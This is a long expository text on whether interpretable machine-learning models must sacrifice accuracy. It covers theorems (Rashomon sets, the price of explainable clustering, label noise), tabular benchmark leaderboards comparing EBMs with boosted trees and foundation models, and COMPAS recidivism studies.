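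In a round-number version of their main example, a college has 500 applicants from an advantaged group and 500 from a disadvantaged group. Only applicants with both good grades and a good essay will do well. In the advantaged group, 450 have good grades, and 360 of those also have good essays. In the disadvantaged group, 50 have good grades, and 10 of those also have good essays. For simplicity, the college ignores essays and picks at random among applicants with good grades. If it admits 100 people, it can expect 74 who will do well and 10 from the disadvantaged group. If it instead admits the 10 disadvantaged applicants with both good grades and good essays first, then fills the other 90 places at random from the remaining 490 with good grades, it can expect about 76 who will do well and about 17 from the disadvantaged group.

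This improved rule treats a disadvantaged applicant with a good essay differently from an advantaged applicant with an equally good one, which the law may forbid. The most accurate rule, which ranks everyone by true quality, would fill the college's first 370 places with 360 advantaged and 10 disadvantaged applicants, cutting the disadvantaged share from 10 per cent under the simple rule to under 3 per cent. The theorem guarantees only that some more complicated rule beats the simple one on both counts, not that the most accurate rule does.

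Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that f is known. The average in each cell is therefore exact, however few applicants the cell contains, and dividing the cells further cannot introduce estimation error. They acknowledge that modellers often simplify because simpler models do better on new cases. The proof also does not depend on whether anyone can read the rule. A more general version covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to applicants of different quality, provided the score is their true average, and a neural network could be such a rule. The result is therefore stronger evidence against discarding information than against readability.

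### The price of describing clusters with a tree

In clustering, theorists have worked out almost exactly how much worse the result can get when a decision tree has to define the groups. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled cases into k groups. The k-medians version picks k centres to minimise the total distance from the cases to their nearest centres, and the k-means version uses squared distances. The boundaries between the groups may depend on every input at once, which makes them hard to describe. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), Dasgupta and colleagues asked how much the total must rise if the groups are defined by a tree with k leaves that compares a single input with a threshold at each split. They called the worst-case ratio of the tree's total to the unrestricted minimum the price of explainability.

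For two clusters they proved that the price is at most 2 for k-medians and 4 for k-means. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians it is never more than

1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(k−1).

The bound is 2 times the optimum for two clusters, about 3.8 times for ten and about 6.2 times for a hundred. It is close to the best possible, because there are data sets on which every such tree has a cost at least about ln k times the optimum when k, the number of clusters, is large. The worst-case ratio for k-means is much higher, growing at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k.

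The sum in the k-medians bound comes from an algorithm that draws random thresholds until every centre has its own leaf. Suppose a case is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a much larger distance D from each of the other k − 1 centres, with each centre lying along a different input. The first threshold separates the case from its own centre with a probability of about 1/((k−1)D). The case is then assigned to a centre at distance D, so this possibility adds about 1/(k−1) to its expected distance. Once a threshold has split off one of the distant centres, the next threshold adds about 1/(k−2), and so on until the last adds 1. Gupta and colleagues proved that no arrangement of centres is worse for the algorithm than this one.

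These figures are for the worst possible data, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical data often allow good explainable clusterings. The figures concern total distance, with no true labels to predict, so they translate only loosely into an accuracy gap. They also depend on the definition of a readable clustering. *SpEx* (2025) describes earlier work with a more flexible kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though the result is arguably less explainable. Some later research has looked at how to reach the known bounds. Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* that an AI research agent proved that an algorithm without randomness can achieve the 1 + H(k−1) guarantee for a fixed number of clusters or inputs.

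### The Rashomon argument

Breiman's 2001 paper also contained the basis for an argument against a trade-off. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If many models fit well, some of them may be simple. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) formalized this idea mathematically.

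The Rashomon set of a class F contains every model f in F for which

L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ,

where L is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest loss in the class, and θ is a small margin. If the best model misclassifies 20 per cent of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 21 per cent. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives margins of 1 to 3 per cent as typical. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

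Semenova and colleagues first suppose that the simple class is drawn at random from the complex one. If 1 per cent of 100,000 complex models are good, a random selection of 526 has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the selection must contain 5,156 models for the same chance. They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses scorecards by drawing linear models at random.

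Their main theorem therefore uses a different assumption. Let F1 be the simple class and F2 a complex class that contains it. Every model in the Rashomon set of F2 must be within a distance δ of some model in F1. The loss must also be smooth, so that moving a model by δ changes its loss on any case by at most Kδ, for some constant K. Finally, the Rashomon set must be large enough to hold several non-overlapping balls of radius δ. The packing number B is the largest number of models in the set that are all more than 2δ apart. Under these conditions, the Rashomon set contains at least B models from F1.

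The model at the centre of each ball has a simple neighbour within the ball, and the balls do not overlap, so there are at least as many simple models as balls. Smoothness limits how much accuracy a neighbour can lose. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, its average loss is at most 0.01 higher than that of the model at the centre. The theorem also guarantees that the training losses of these simple models are close to their true losses, within a margin that depends on the complexity of F1 and not on that of F2.

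The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that each complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple neighbour. The best complex model is in that set, so it has a simple neighbour that is nearly as accurate, however small the set is. A large Rashomon set adds more such simple models and, more usefully, makes a coarser approximation good enough. It doesn't help if the simple models all lie in another part of the complex class. The smoothness assumption is also restrictive. The share of correct classifications is not smooth, because a tiny change in a score can flip a prediction, so the theorem suits losses on predicted probabilities better than the accuracy figures people usually quote.

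"Simple" in this theorem refers to standard measures of a class's complexity, such as VC dimension, not to how easily a person can read its models. A class of a hundred enormous neural networks would be very simple by these measures. A readable type of model may have to grow too large to read before it gives a close enough approximation. Semenova and colleagues list known approximation results, including one for functions that are constant on each of N fixed pieces of the input space, as a tree is on its leaves. The error bound is proportional to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many pieces. Semenova and colleagues write that most of their conditions are not easy to verify for the methods and data people use. They suggest checking whether many different algorithms reach similar accuracy, as a practical sign of a large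 Rashomon set.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied the assumption about neighbours for decision trees. They asked when trees built from a given family of simple questions can match a yes-or-no concept, and proved that there are only three possibilities. In the first, trees cannot come arbitrarily close to the concept for some distributions of data. In the second, they always can, but no limit on their depth holds across all distributions. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

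Bressan and colleagues give the example of a concept that is true of the points inside a ball. A decision tree can capture this concept by asking which side of a flat plane a point lies on, but not by asking about single coordinates. The tree is likely to need more of these plane questions as the data lie closer to the ball's surface. If an empty gap surrounds the ball, a fixed depth is enough. They do not say how to find such a tree, and it may still be far too deep for anyone to read.

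A simple model need not imitate a complex one to be as accurate. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines the smallest error that any explanation below a given complexity must make in reproducing a black box's behaviour. But two models can each be right about 70 per cent of the time and still disagree on many cases. A theorem about how poorly simple models imitate a given network therefore sets no minimum for their prediction error.

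### From noise to simpler models

The Rashomon theorem does not explain why there should be many good models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that noise in the outcomes is the cause, and describes a chain of four steps.

Random errors in the labels increase the variance of a model's loss. A model that is wrong on 10 per cent of cases has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 30 per cent of labels flip at random, the same model is wrong on 34 per cent, and the variance rises to 0.22. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a less reliable guide to performance on new cases. The analyst sees disappointing results on held-out data and moves to a simpler class of models, for instance by limiting the depth of a tree. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model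 will be good enough.

Semenova and colleagues proved the first step and supported the second with a bound on the gap between training and true error that grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance and n the number of cases. For the third, they added noise to four real data sets and found that cross-validation, which tests models on held-out parts of the data, chose shallower CART trees. For the fourth, they proved that the Rashomon ratio is higher for shallower trees under certain assumptions, including that every leaf of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong. On 19 data sets, they also found that the ratio fell as the models became more complex. In a separate experiment, they flipped up to 25 per cent of the labels in 12 data sets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

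The second and third steps are about estimation error, so they weaken as data accumulate. An analyst with millions of noisy records has much less reason to simplify than one with a few hundred. The fourth step is also limited, because the Rashomon ratio compares each model only with the best one in its own class. A simple class can contain many models that are nearly as accurate as its best, even when that best model is much less accurate than the best in a larger class. Only the held-out results in the third step rule this out.

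### How random errors shrink an accuracy gap

Noise also narrows accuracy gaps directly, whatever the amount of training data. Suppose a model is right about a share a of cases, and a share r of the labels then flips at random. The model now scores as correct on the cases it had right whose labels did not flip, and on those it had wrong whose labels did:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − 2r)a.

The term r is the same for every model, so a gap of g between two models shrinks to (1 − 2r)g. The table shows this gap for two models that start 10 points apart.

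| Labels flipped | Black box correct | Interpretable model correct | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 10% | 86% | 78% | 8 points |
| 20% | 77% | 71% | 6 points |
| 30% | 68% | 64% | 4 points |
| 40% | 59% | 57% | 2 points |

If the two outcomes are equally common, gaps in AUC shrink by the same factor. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that between 8.0 and 38.5 per cent of labels in real data sets are wrong. A 10-point gap would shrink to 8.4 points at the lower rate and 2.3 points at the higher. Noise can also enlarge a Rashomon set with a fixed margin. At r = 0.3, a margin of 1 point admits every model that would be within 2.5 points of the best on clean labels.

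Random flips alone cannot make the less accurate model the better one, but they do make the difference harder to detect. Detecting a gap of 4 points takes roughly six times as many test cases as detecting a gap of 10.

How much the smaller gap matters depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcome itself is partly random, as when a released prisoner's future depends on whether he finds a job, the black box can gain only 4 points. If clerks have recorded the outcomes wrongly, the black box is still right about ten more people in a hundred, but errors in the test labels make the gap look smaller. Semenova and colleagues include both kinds of noise in their account, but only randomness in the outcome supports the view that the simpler model loses little accuracy.

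The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. Only cases on which the two models disagree contribute to the gap between them, so if the noise falls entirely on cases where they agree, the gap stays at 10 points.

### Rudin on noisy and non-noisy problems

In her 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin argues from this work that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally do not occur together if there is enough noise and the simple class of models can represent the complex one well enough. She exempts photographs and language, which she considers non-noisy, and thinks noisy and non-noisy problems differ so much that they amount to separate fields of machine learning.

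She writes that the complex neural networks that dominate vision and language "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on very many tables, now test that prediction. She thinks many noisy problems need sparse GAMs or optimised trees, which are slightly more complex than linear models.

Dziugaite and colleagues provide independent support for treating the two kinds of problem differently. They point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of training cases. With C = 100 and m = 10,000, C/m is 1 per cent and √(C/m) is 10 per cent. A large class then loses much of its disadvantage on limited data, so a restriction that raises approximation error brings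 little benefit to offset it.

But noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple model to do well. The exclusive-or borrowers have no noise, and a tree with four leaves predicts them perfectly. If 30 per cent of their outcomes flip at random, the tree is right 70 per cent of the time and the best additive cut-off 60 per cent. The noise narrows the gap, but additive models are still unsuitable for the task because the AUC of any such model stays at 0.5.

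Language also doesn't fit Rudin's division well. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word of a text, which is a noisy task because the preceding words seldom determine the next one. But complex networks do far better at it than short formulas or small trees. Her second condition explains this better than her first, since nobody has found a simple class of models that comes close to what these networks compute.

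## Benchmarks across many data tables

The theorems show that a readable model can match an opaque one under certain conditions. To measure how often this happens on real tables, researchers use benchmarks, which are collections of data sets on which they run every model under the same rules. A benchmark of fifty or two hundred tables is better evidence about the usual accuracy gap than Breiman's ten data sets, but its result depends on which readable models it includes and on whether the score measures how often a model wins or by how much.

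### Models with at most seven parts

In 2022, Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and two colleagues published a comparison of readable and opaque models on 90 tables with yes-or-no outcomes. They allowed a readable model at most seven parts, meaning leaves in a decision tree, rules in a rule set or weights in a logistic regression. They took this limit from psychological research on how much information people can hold in mind. Their opaque models included random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate the two outcomes with a curved boundary. They also counted trees, rule sets and regressions with more than fifty parts as opaque.

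For each table, the team compared the best opaque model with the best readable one by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real positives with the share of real positives that the model flags. The opaque model scored higher on 62 of the 90 tables, or 69 per cent. The difference was small on most tables, but the opaque model was far ahead on a few and the readable model was far ahead on a few others, so an average gap would describe hardly any of the tables well.

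*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for managers about the same research, gives a similar figure the opposite meaning. It says a readable model could replace an opaque one "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70 per cent of the tables. Both statements can be true if about 35 of the 62 losses were too small to matter. But the article gives no threshold for what counts as a sacrifice, and it may have reversed the figure's meaning by mistake.

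The design favoured the opaque models. The team picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test cases themselves, from up to six opaque candidates but only three readable ones, and luck usually inflates the best of six scores more than the best of three. The limit of seven parts was also strict, and the study included no GAMs. The 69 per cent figure is best read as a result about very small models.

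The team also trained small models on the predictions of the best opaque model instead of the recorded outcomes. These small models were slightly more accurate on average than those trained on the outcomes, perhaps because the opaque model had already filtered out some of the noise.

### Larger readable models

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on twenty tables. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because they used 68,500 training runs to search for good settings, about 245 for each combination of model and table. A smaller evaluation, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five GAMs with six common models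 on twelve tables and also found modern GAMs competitive.

This is good evidence against the claim that accuracy on tabular data requires opacity, but weaker evidence about how GAMs usually compare with black-box models. Even if GAMs were slightly less accurate on most tables, there would be no strict trade-off.

The largest of these comparisons, by Billa and colleagues, included no opaque models. They tested readable methods on 216 real tables, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. They count sixteen methods, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, with four on both lists. They excluded simulated tables because many come from exact physical equations, which would favour methods that search for formulas. The study therefore cannot measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models, but it helps show which readable model to use when measuring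 it, because a weak choice makes the gap look larger than it is.

For numerical outcomes, the EBM ranked first. The next three were PySR, a program that searches for formulas; IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks; and polynomial regression, which adds powers and products of the inputs to a linear model. Ordinary linear models and single decision trees ranked lower. The EBM's lead over PySR was not statistically significant. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability calculation, did badly, but the other methods had no clear order. GOSDT's optimal trees were smaller than greedy ones and about as accurate, perhaps slightly less so. This result is weaker than the average gain of one or two points Babbar and colleagues cited for optimal trees.

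PySR performed worse relative to the other methods as the tables grew. More computing time did not help, and its formulas stayed short no matter how many rows it had. Billa and colleagues attribute this to the program's strong preference for short formulas. The result fits the theory that restricting a model helps less as data accumulate.

Billa and colleagues also describe an "interpretability tax" on computing time. More flexible methods such as EBMs and polynomial regression took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the simplest ones. IGANN was the slowest apart from PySR, which used all the time allowed. But the limit for a final fit was only five minutes on a single processor core. A hospital or bank that retrains its model once a month would hardly notice such a delay, but it would be a burden for anyone who needs thousands of models or has to update one constantly.

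### Neural networks trained in advance on artificial tables

For many years, the leading opaque models for tabular data were boosted trees, such as LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. They work like an EBM without its main restriction, so each tree can combine many inputs. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that need no retraining for a new table, have now overtaken them. TabPFN introduced the approach for small tables in 2023 and has had many successors.

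In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain how they built one of these using only artificial training tables. To make a table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and computes each quantity in it as a random function of its causes. It then turns some of the quantities into columns and one into the outcome. The network receives the rows, some with outcomes and some without, and must predict the missing outcomes. The first of three training stages had 500,000 rounds of 64 tables each.

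A lender can then give the trained network its records of past borrowers and a new applicant's details. The network processes them together and outputs a probability, without changing any of its roughly 29 million weights. This makes it harder to inspect than a random forest, which, once fitted to the lender's data, is at least a fixed set of trees that somebody could print out. The foundation model never produces a separate rule for this lender, because the records of past borrowers are part of the input to every prediction.

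### Elo ratings on TabArena

TabArena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their results on 51 tables, 38 for classification (predicting a category) and 13 for regression (predicting a number). Cheng and colleagues print the complete ranking of 99 entries as it stood in October 2026. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players have ratings R1 and R2, the expected chance that the first beats the second is

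1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400)).

Each game on TabArena compares two models on one table, and the model with the lower error wins. Only differences between ratings matter, and the leaderboard sets the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000. When several tuned versions of each model are combined, LightGBM has a rating of 1,410 and the EBM has 1,254. The difference is 156, so LightGBM should win on 1/(1 + 10^(−156/400)), or about 71 per cent, of tables.

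The table gives the same calculation for other entries. The last column shows what TabArena calls improvability, the average percentage by which error would fall if the best entry for each data table replaced the model.

| Entry | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 1,561 | 85% | 12.5% |
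| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,410 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest, tuned and combined | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

The EBM rates above the random forest, Breiman's main example of an accurate but unreadable method. A readable model should have lower error than boosted trees, formerly the best opaque models, on more than a quarter of tables. It should have lower error than Kumo-Tabular on about one table in fifty. Readable models have improved a lot since 2001, but the best opaque models have recently improved faster.

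These figures slightly overstate how well a readable EBM performs, because the entry combines several EBMs with different settings. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, has a rating of 1,220. The ratings are also uncertain. The error bar for Kumo-Tabular runs from about 1,858 to 2,118, though even the bottom of that range is 600 points above the EBM.

The EBM does worse on numerical outcomes. LightGBM should beat it on 89 per cent of the regression tables, compared with 66 per cent of the classification tables. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs outperform other readable models on numerical outcomes, so most others would probably do worse still. The linear model's rating on the regression tables is only 435. There are just 13 of these tables, though, so a few unusual ones could change the ratings considerably.

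### Frequent wins and small margins

An Elo rating is based on wins, regardless of their margin. If one model were right 84.1 per cent of the time on every table and another 84.0 per cent, the first would win every game between them, and the formula would put no limit on the difference between their ratings, even though few users would care which model they used.

Improvability takes the size of the gap into account. Suppose error is the share of cases a model gets wrong, and the EBM's error on some table is 10 per cent. If every model had exactly its average improvability on that table, the best entry's error would be 7.9 per cent, Kumo-Tabular's 8.3 per cent, LightGBM's 9.6 per cent and the linear model's 12 per cent. LightGBM would then lead the EBM by less than half a percentage point, even though it wins 71 per cent of the time, and Kumo-Tabular would lead it by 1.7 points. Both gaps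 would be larger on a table where the EBM made more errors, because improvability is a proportion of the error.

On the classification tables in a second leaderboard, BeyondArena, the best linear model wins nearly as often as the best random forest but tends to lose by more. The leaderboard has 142 tables, including some on which the test cases come from a later period or from different groups than the training cases. None of its 41 entries is an EBM, so the only familiar readable models are linear ones. On the 98 classification tables, the best linear entry has a rating of 948 and the best random forest 962, so the linear model should beat the forest 48 per cent of the time. But its improvability is 31.0 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for the forest. This resembles the pattern that Goethals and her colleagues found, in which a readable model does well on many tables and fails badly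 on a few.

The foundation models also have a smaller lead on BeyondArena, where the top entry should beat LightGBM on 83 per cent of tables, compared with 96 per cent on TabArena. TabArena may therefore overstate how much a foundation model would help a lender or hospital whose future cases differ from its past ones.

### The gap in percentage points

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports the share of cases classified correctly on four collections of tables. Two draw on the classification tables of TabArena and BeyondArena, and the other two, CC-18 and TALENT, are older.

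| Model | CC-18 (69 tables) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL3 | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Random forest | 84.2% | 86.7% | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM trails TabICLv2 by between 1.4 and 5.1 percentage points. Its average deficit, weighted by the number of tables, is 3.5 points, compared with 2.4 for CatBoost and 8.5 for logistic regression. On TabArena-Lite the EBM is 1.5 points behind, and the Elo ratings for TabArena's classification tables imply that TabICLv2 beats it 82 per cent of the time. These two comparisons used different settings and measures of error, so they do not match exactly, but they are compatible because a model can win often with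 a small average lead.

Whether a gap of 3.5 points matters depends on the use. For a bank with 100,000 applicants, it means 3,500 more correct classifications. A doctor who sees forty patients a month might get one or two more correct predictions, and could reasonably prefer a model whose mistakes are easier to notice. The gap is much smaller than the one for logistic regression, so most of the accuracy people lose with a plain linear model comes from choosing that model rather than from requiring a readable one.

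For numerical outcomes, the gap is again larger. Eisenberg and colleagues tested models on 119 such tables from TALENT. They measured typical error relative to the spread of the outcome, so a model that always predicts the average scores about 1. TabICLv2 scored 0.479, CatBoost 0.537, the EBM 0.601 and a plain linear model 0.702. The EBM's error is about 25 per cent larger than TabICLv2's.

### A linear rule built by an opaque model

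The second row of the accuracy table shows Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL3, which they call interpretable by design. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points on average and outperforms CatBoost in 266 of the 386 comparisons. It predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, as a linear model does, but the weights differ from case to case.

Before any new case arrives, TabICLv2 predicts the outcome of every past case without access to that case's own label. TICL3 then fits one linear model for the whole table to these predicted probabilities. The recorded outcomes affect the linear model only through TabICLv2's predictions. Goethals and her colleagues similarly trained small models on an opaque model's predictions.

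TabICLv2 converts each new case into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the case. TICL3 finds the 400 past cases with the most similar representations. It then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on these neighbours, giving the closest ones the most weight. The sum of the two models is the rule for this case.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the shared rule for borrowers is 0.10 + 0.08 for each missed payment. For one applicant, the correction is 0.04 + 0.05 for each missed payment − 0.01 for each year in the same job. The combined rule is

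risk = 0.14 + 0.13 × missed payments − 0.01 × years in job.

An applicant with two missed payments and five years in the job has a risk of 0.14 + 0.26 − 0.05 = 0.35. The applicant can check this sum and see that the missed payments raised the estimate. A rule built from another applicant's neighbours might add only 0.02 for a missed payment.

An opaque model still chose the neighbours and supplied the targets for both linear models, so nobody can see why a missed payment counts for 0.13 in one case and 0.02 in another. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights do not explain how an input affected the choice of neighbours or the weights themselves. An input with a weight of zero may have changed the prediction by changing the neighbours. For example, a lender's system could have used an applicant's postcode even if the postcode had no weight in the final sum.

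Their own experiments strengthen this objection. On ten tables, the shared linear model, which a person could read once and apply to every case, was right 76.1 per cent of the time. Adding the local correction raised this to 89.9 per cent. A faster version of TICL3 blends linear models fitted in advance for different regions of the data. In 43.8 per cent of the real cases they examined, all of this version's weights for the predicted class were zero, so the visible rule was just a constant chosen by the opaque part. Yet this version was almost exactly as accurate as the standard one.

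A comparison with MAPLE, an older method, also suggests that the accuracy comes mainly from the foundation model. MAPLE also ends in a local linear rule, but it uses a random forest to decide which past cases are relevant. It was 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than TICL3 on the four collections. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the foundation model's contribution.

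Eisenberg and colleagues also built four artificial tasks in which they knew which inputs determined each outcome. They scored how well the inputs with the largest weights matched those inputs, with 1 meaning a perfect match. TICL3 averaged 0.54, ahead of MAPLE at 0.49 and the EBM at 0.46. LIME, a post-hoc method that approximates an opaque model around a single case, averaged 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that LIME's scores do not determine any prediction, so the comparison is not quite fair. But it does show that weights used to make a prediction are not necessarily a good guide to what matters in the data.

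TICL3 is readable only in its last step. That may be enough for someone checking the arithmetic behind a single decision. But understanding how the system treats applicants in general requires a rule that stays the same for every applicant, so the EBM's deficit of 3.5 points is more relevant for that purpose. A possible compromise is to train an EBM on a foundation model's predictions and then discard the foundation model. The resulting EBM would be fully readable, but none of these comparisons includes one, and the small gains that Goethals and her colleagues got from this kind of training give only modest grounds for optimism.

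### Tuning, table size and choice of tables

Eisenberg and colleagues did not tune any of the models for the individual tables, and they ran the EBM without pair terms. Without them, the EBM could not have solved the exclusive-or problem of the borrowers with a new job or a new address. Billa and colleagues attribute IGANN's win over the EBM in an earlier benchmark to the same omission, since the EBM did better in their own tests. Part of the 3.5-point deficit may therefore come from the settings.

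TabArena shows how much tuning can change a comparison. With default settings, LightGBM has a rating of 1,184 and the EBM 1,191, so each should beat the other about half the time. Tuning and combining several versions adds 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's. Leaving out tuning therefore helps the EBM relative to boosted trees, while tuning only the trees would favour them even more than the published ratings do.

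On TabArena, foundation models with default settings beat extensively tuned boosted trees, so Efron's worry about uneven tuning does not easily explain their success. But their developers make many design choices before releasing a model and can check those choices against public leaderboards. Cheng and colleagues used TabArena to measure how much each of their changes helped. If developers keep the changes that raise their rating, the models may gradually come to suit TabArena's 51 tables better than tables in general.

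TabICLv2 is also no longer the best opaque model. Kumo-Tabular should beat it on 91 per cent of TabArena's tables, so the gap between the best opaque model and the EBM is probably wider than in Eisenberg and colleagues' figures.

The size of their tables probably affects the results in the same direction, because a restricted model loses less when data are scarce. They used at most 1,600 training cases and 400 test cases from each table, while 22 of TabArena's 51 tables have more than 10,000 rows. The limit also makes results for individual tables unreliable. At an accuracy of 85 per cent, chance moves a score on 400 cases by about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. Averages over hundreds of tables are much more stable, but a one-point difference on a particular table is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

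The choice of tables affects the gap as much as any other factor. With the same settings and size limits, the EBM's deficit was 1.4 points on BeyondArena and 5.1 on TALENT. Its accuracy also varied more from table to table on TALENT than TabICLv2's, which suggests that much of the difference comes from a minority of tables on which the EBM failed badly. Goethals and her colleagues included simulated tables, and patterns like exclusive-or in some of these could explain a few of their largest gaps. Somebody choosing a model for one table would learn more from trying an EBM and a foundation model on it than from these averages.

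It would help to know in advance which tables favour opaque models. Goethals and her colleagues found that the two groups of tables differed mainly in complexity and noise. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the average performance of readable models from measurable features of a table, such as its size and how closely a straight line fits it. They could explain 64 per cent of the variation between tables with numerical outcomes, but only 28 per cent between tables with yes-or-no outcomes. They could seldom predict which readable method would perform best on a given table with yes-or-no outcomes.

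The leaderboards show that neural networks can improve on older methods for tabular data. They provide less evidence about Rudin's claim, which is only about noisy outcomes, because they do not sort tables by noise. Cheng and colleagues' program discards artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict from the other columns, so their network gets little training on weak signals. They warn that it may do less well on real tables with weak signals, which they think are common.

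## Studies of medical, criminal justice and credit predictions

An average result across hundreds of data tables is a poor guide to any particular decision about bail, a loan or a patient. Researchers have also directly compared interpretable and opaque models on predictions used in such decisions, most often on whether a defendant will reoffend.

### COMPAS and short rule lists

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Within two years, 46 per cent of them faced a new charge. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the comparison counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge, as ProPublica had done.

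The readable model was a rule list, a chain of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. The CORELS algorithm searched for the best list, much as optimal-tree algorithms search for the best tree. A typical list predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no new charge for everyone else.

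On held-out cases, these lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54 per cent of the time. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences as inputs, CORELS found an even shorter list with similar accuracy. They also offered race as an input, but none of the resulting lists used it.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two inputs performed about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the two inputs were age and the number of previous convictions, and a version with seven inputs was right 66.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 for COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*,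 repeated the comparison on 1,000 Broward cases. Their logistic regression with five inputs was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 65 for COMPAS.

Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, did not dispute that simpler methods do about as well. In a reply quoted in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), it said the result further confirmed that COMPAS predicts well and meets an "increasingly accepted" AUC standard of 0.70.

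These results are strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weak evidence about whether complex models predict better. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, and it is opaque because it is secret. A short list that matches its accuracy shows that most of the 137 inputs add little to the prediction. A random forest might still find patterns that both of them miss.

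The rule lists also had the advantage of being trained on Broward records, whereas jurisdictions in several states use COMPAS. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) found that models built in Florida or Kentucky tended to do worse in the other state.

Long questionnaires also give people more chances to make mistakes. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calculates that if clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, a form with 137 entries has a 75 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Her example of the harm is Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Such mistakes may have lowered the accuracy of COMPAS in these comparisons, which use the scores that Broward defendants actually received.

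### Re-arrest predictions from more complex models

Training opaque models on the same records is a better test of complexity. Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with eight other algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines and AdaBoost, an early form of boosting. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy on the Broward data. But they ran most of the other algorithms with default settings, and gave them the same coarse yes-or-no inputs that the rule lists used. The inputs showed whether a defendant was between 26 and 45, for example, but not his exact age. This may have removed detail that a flexible model could have used.

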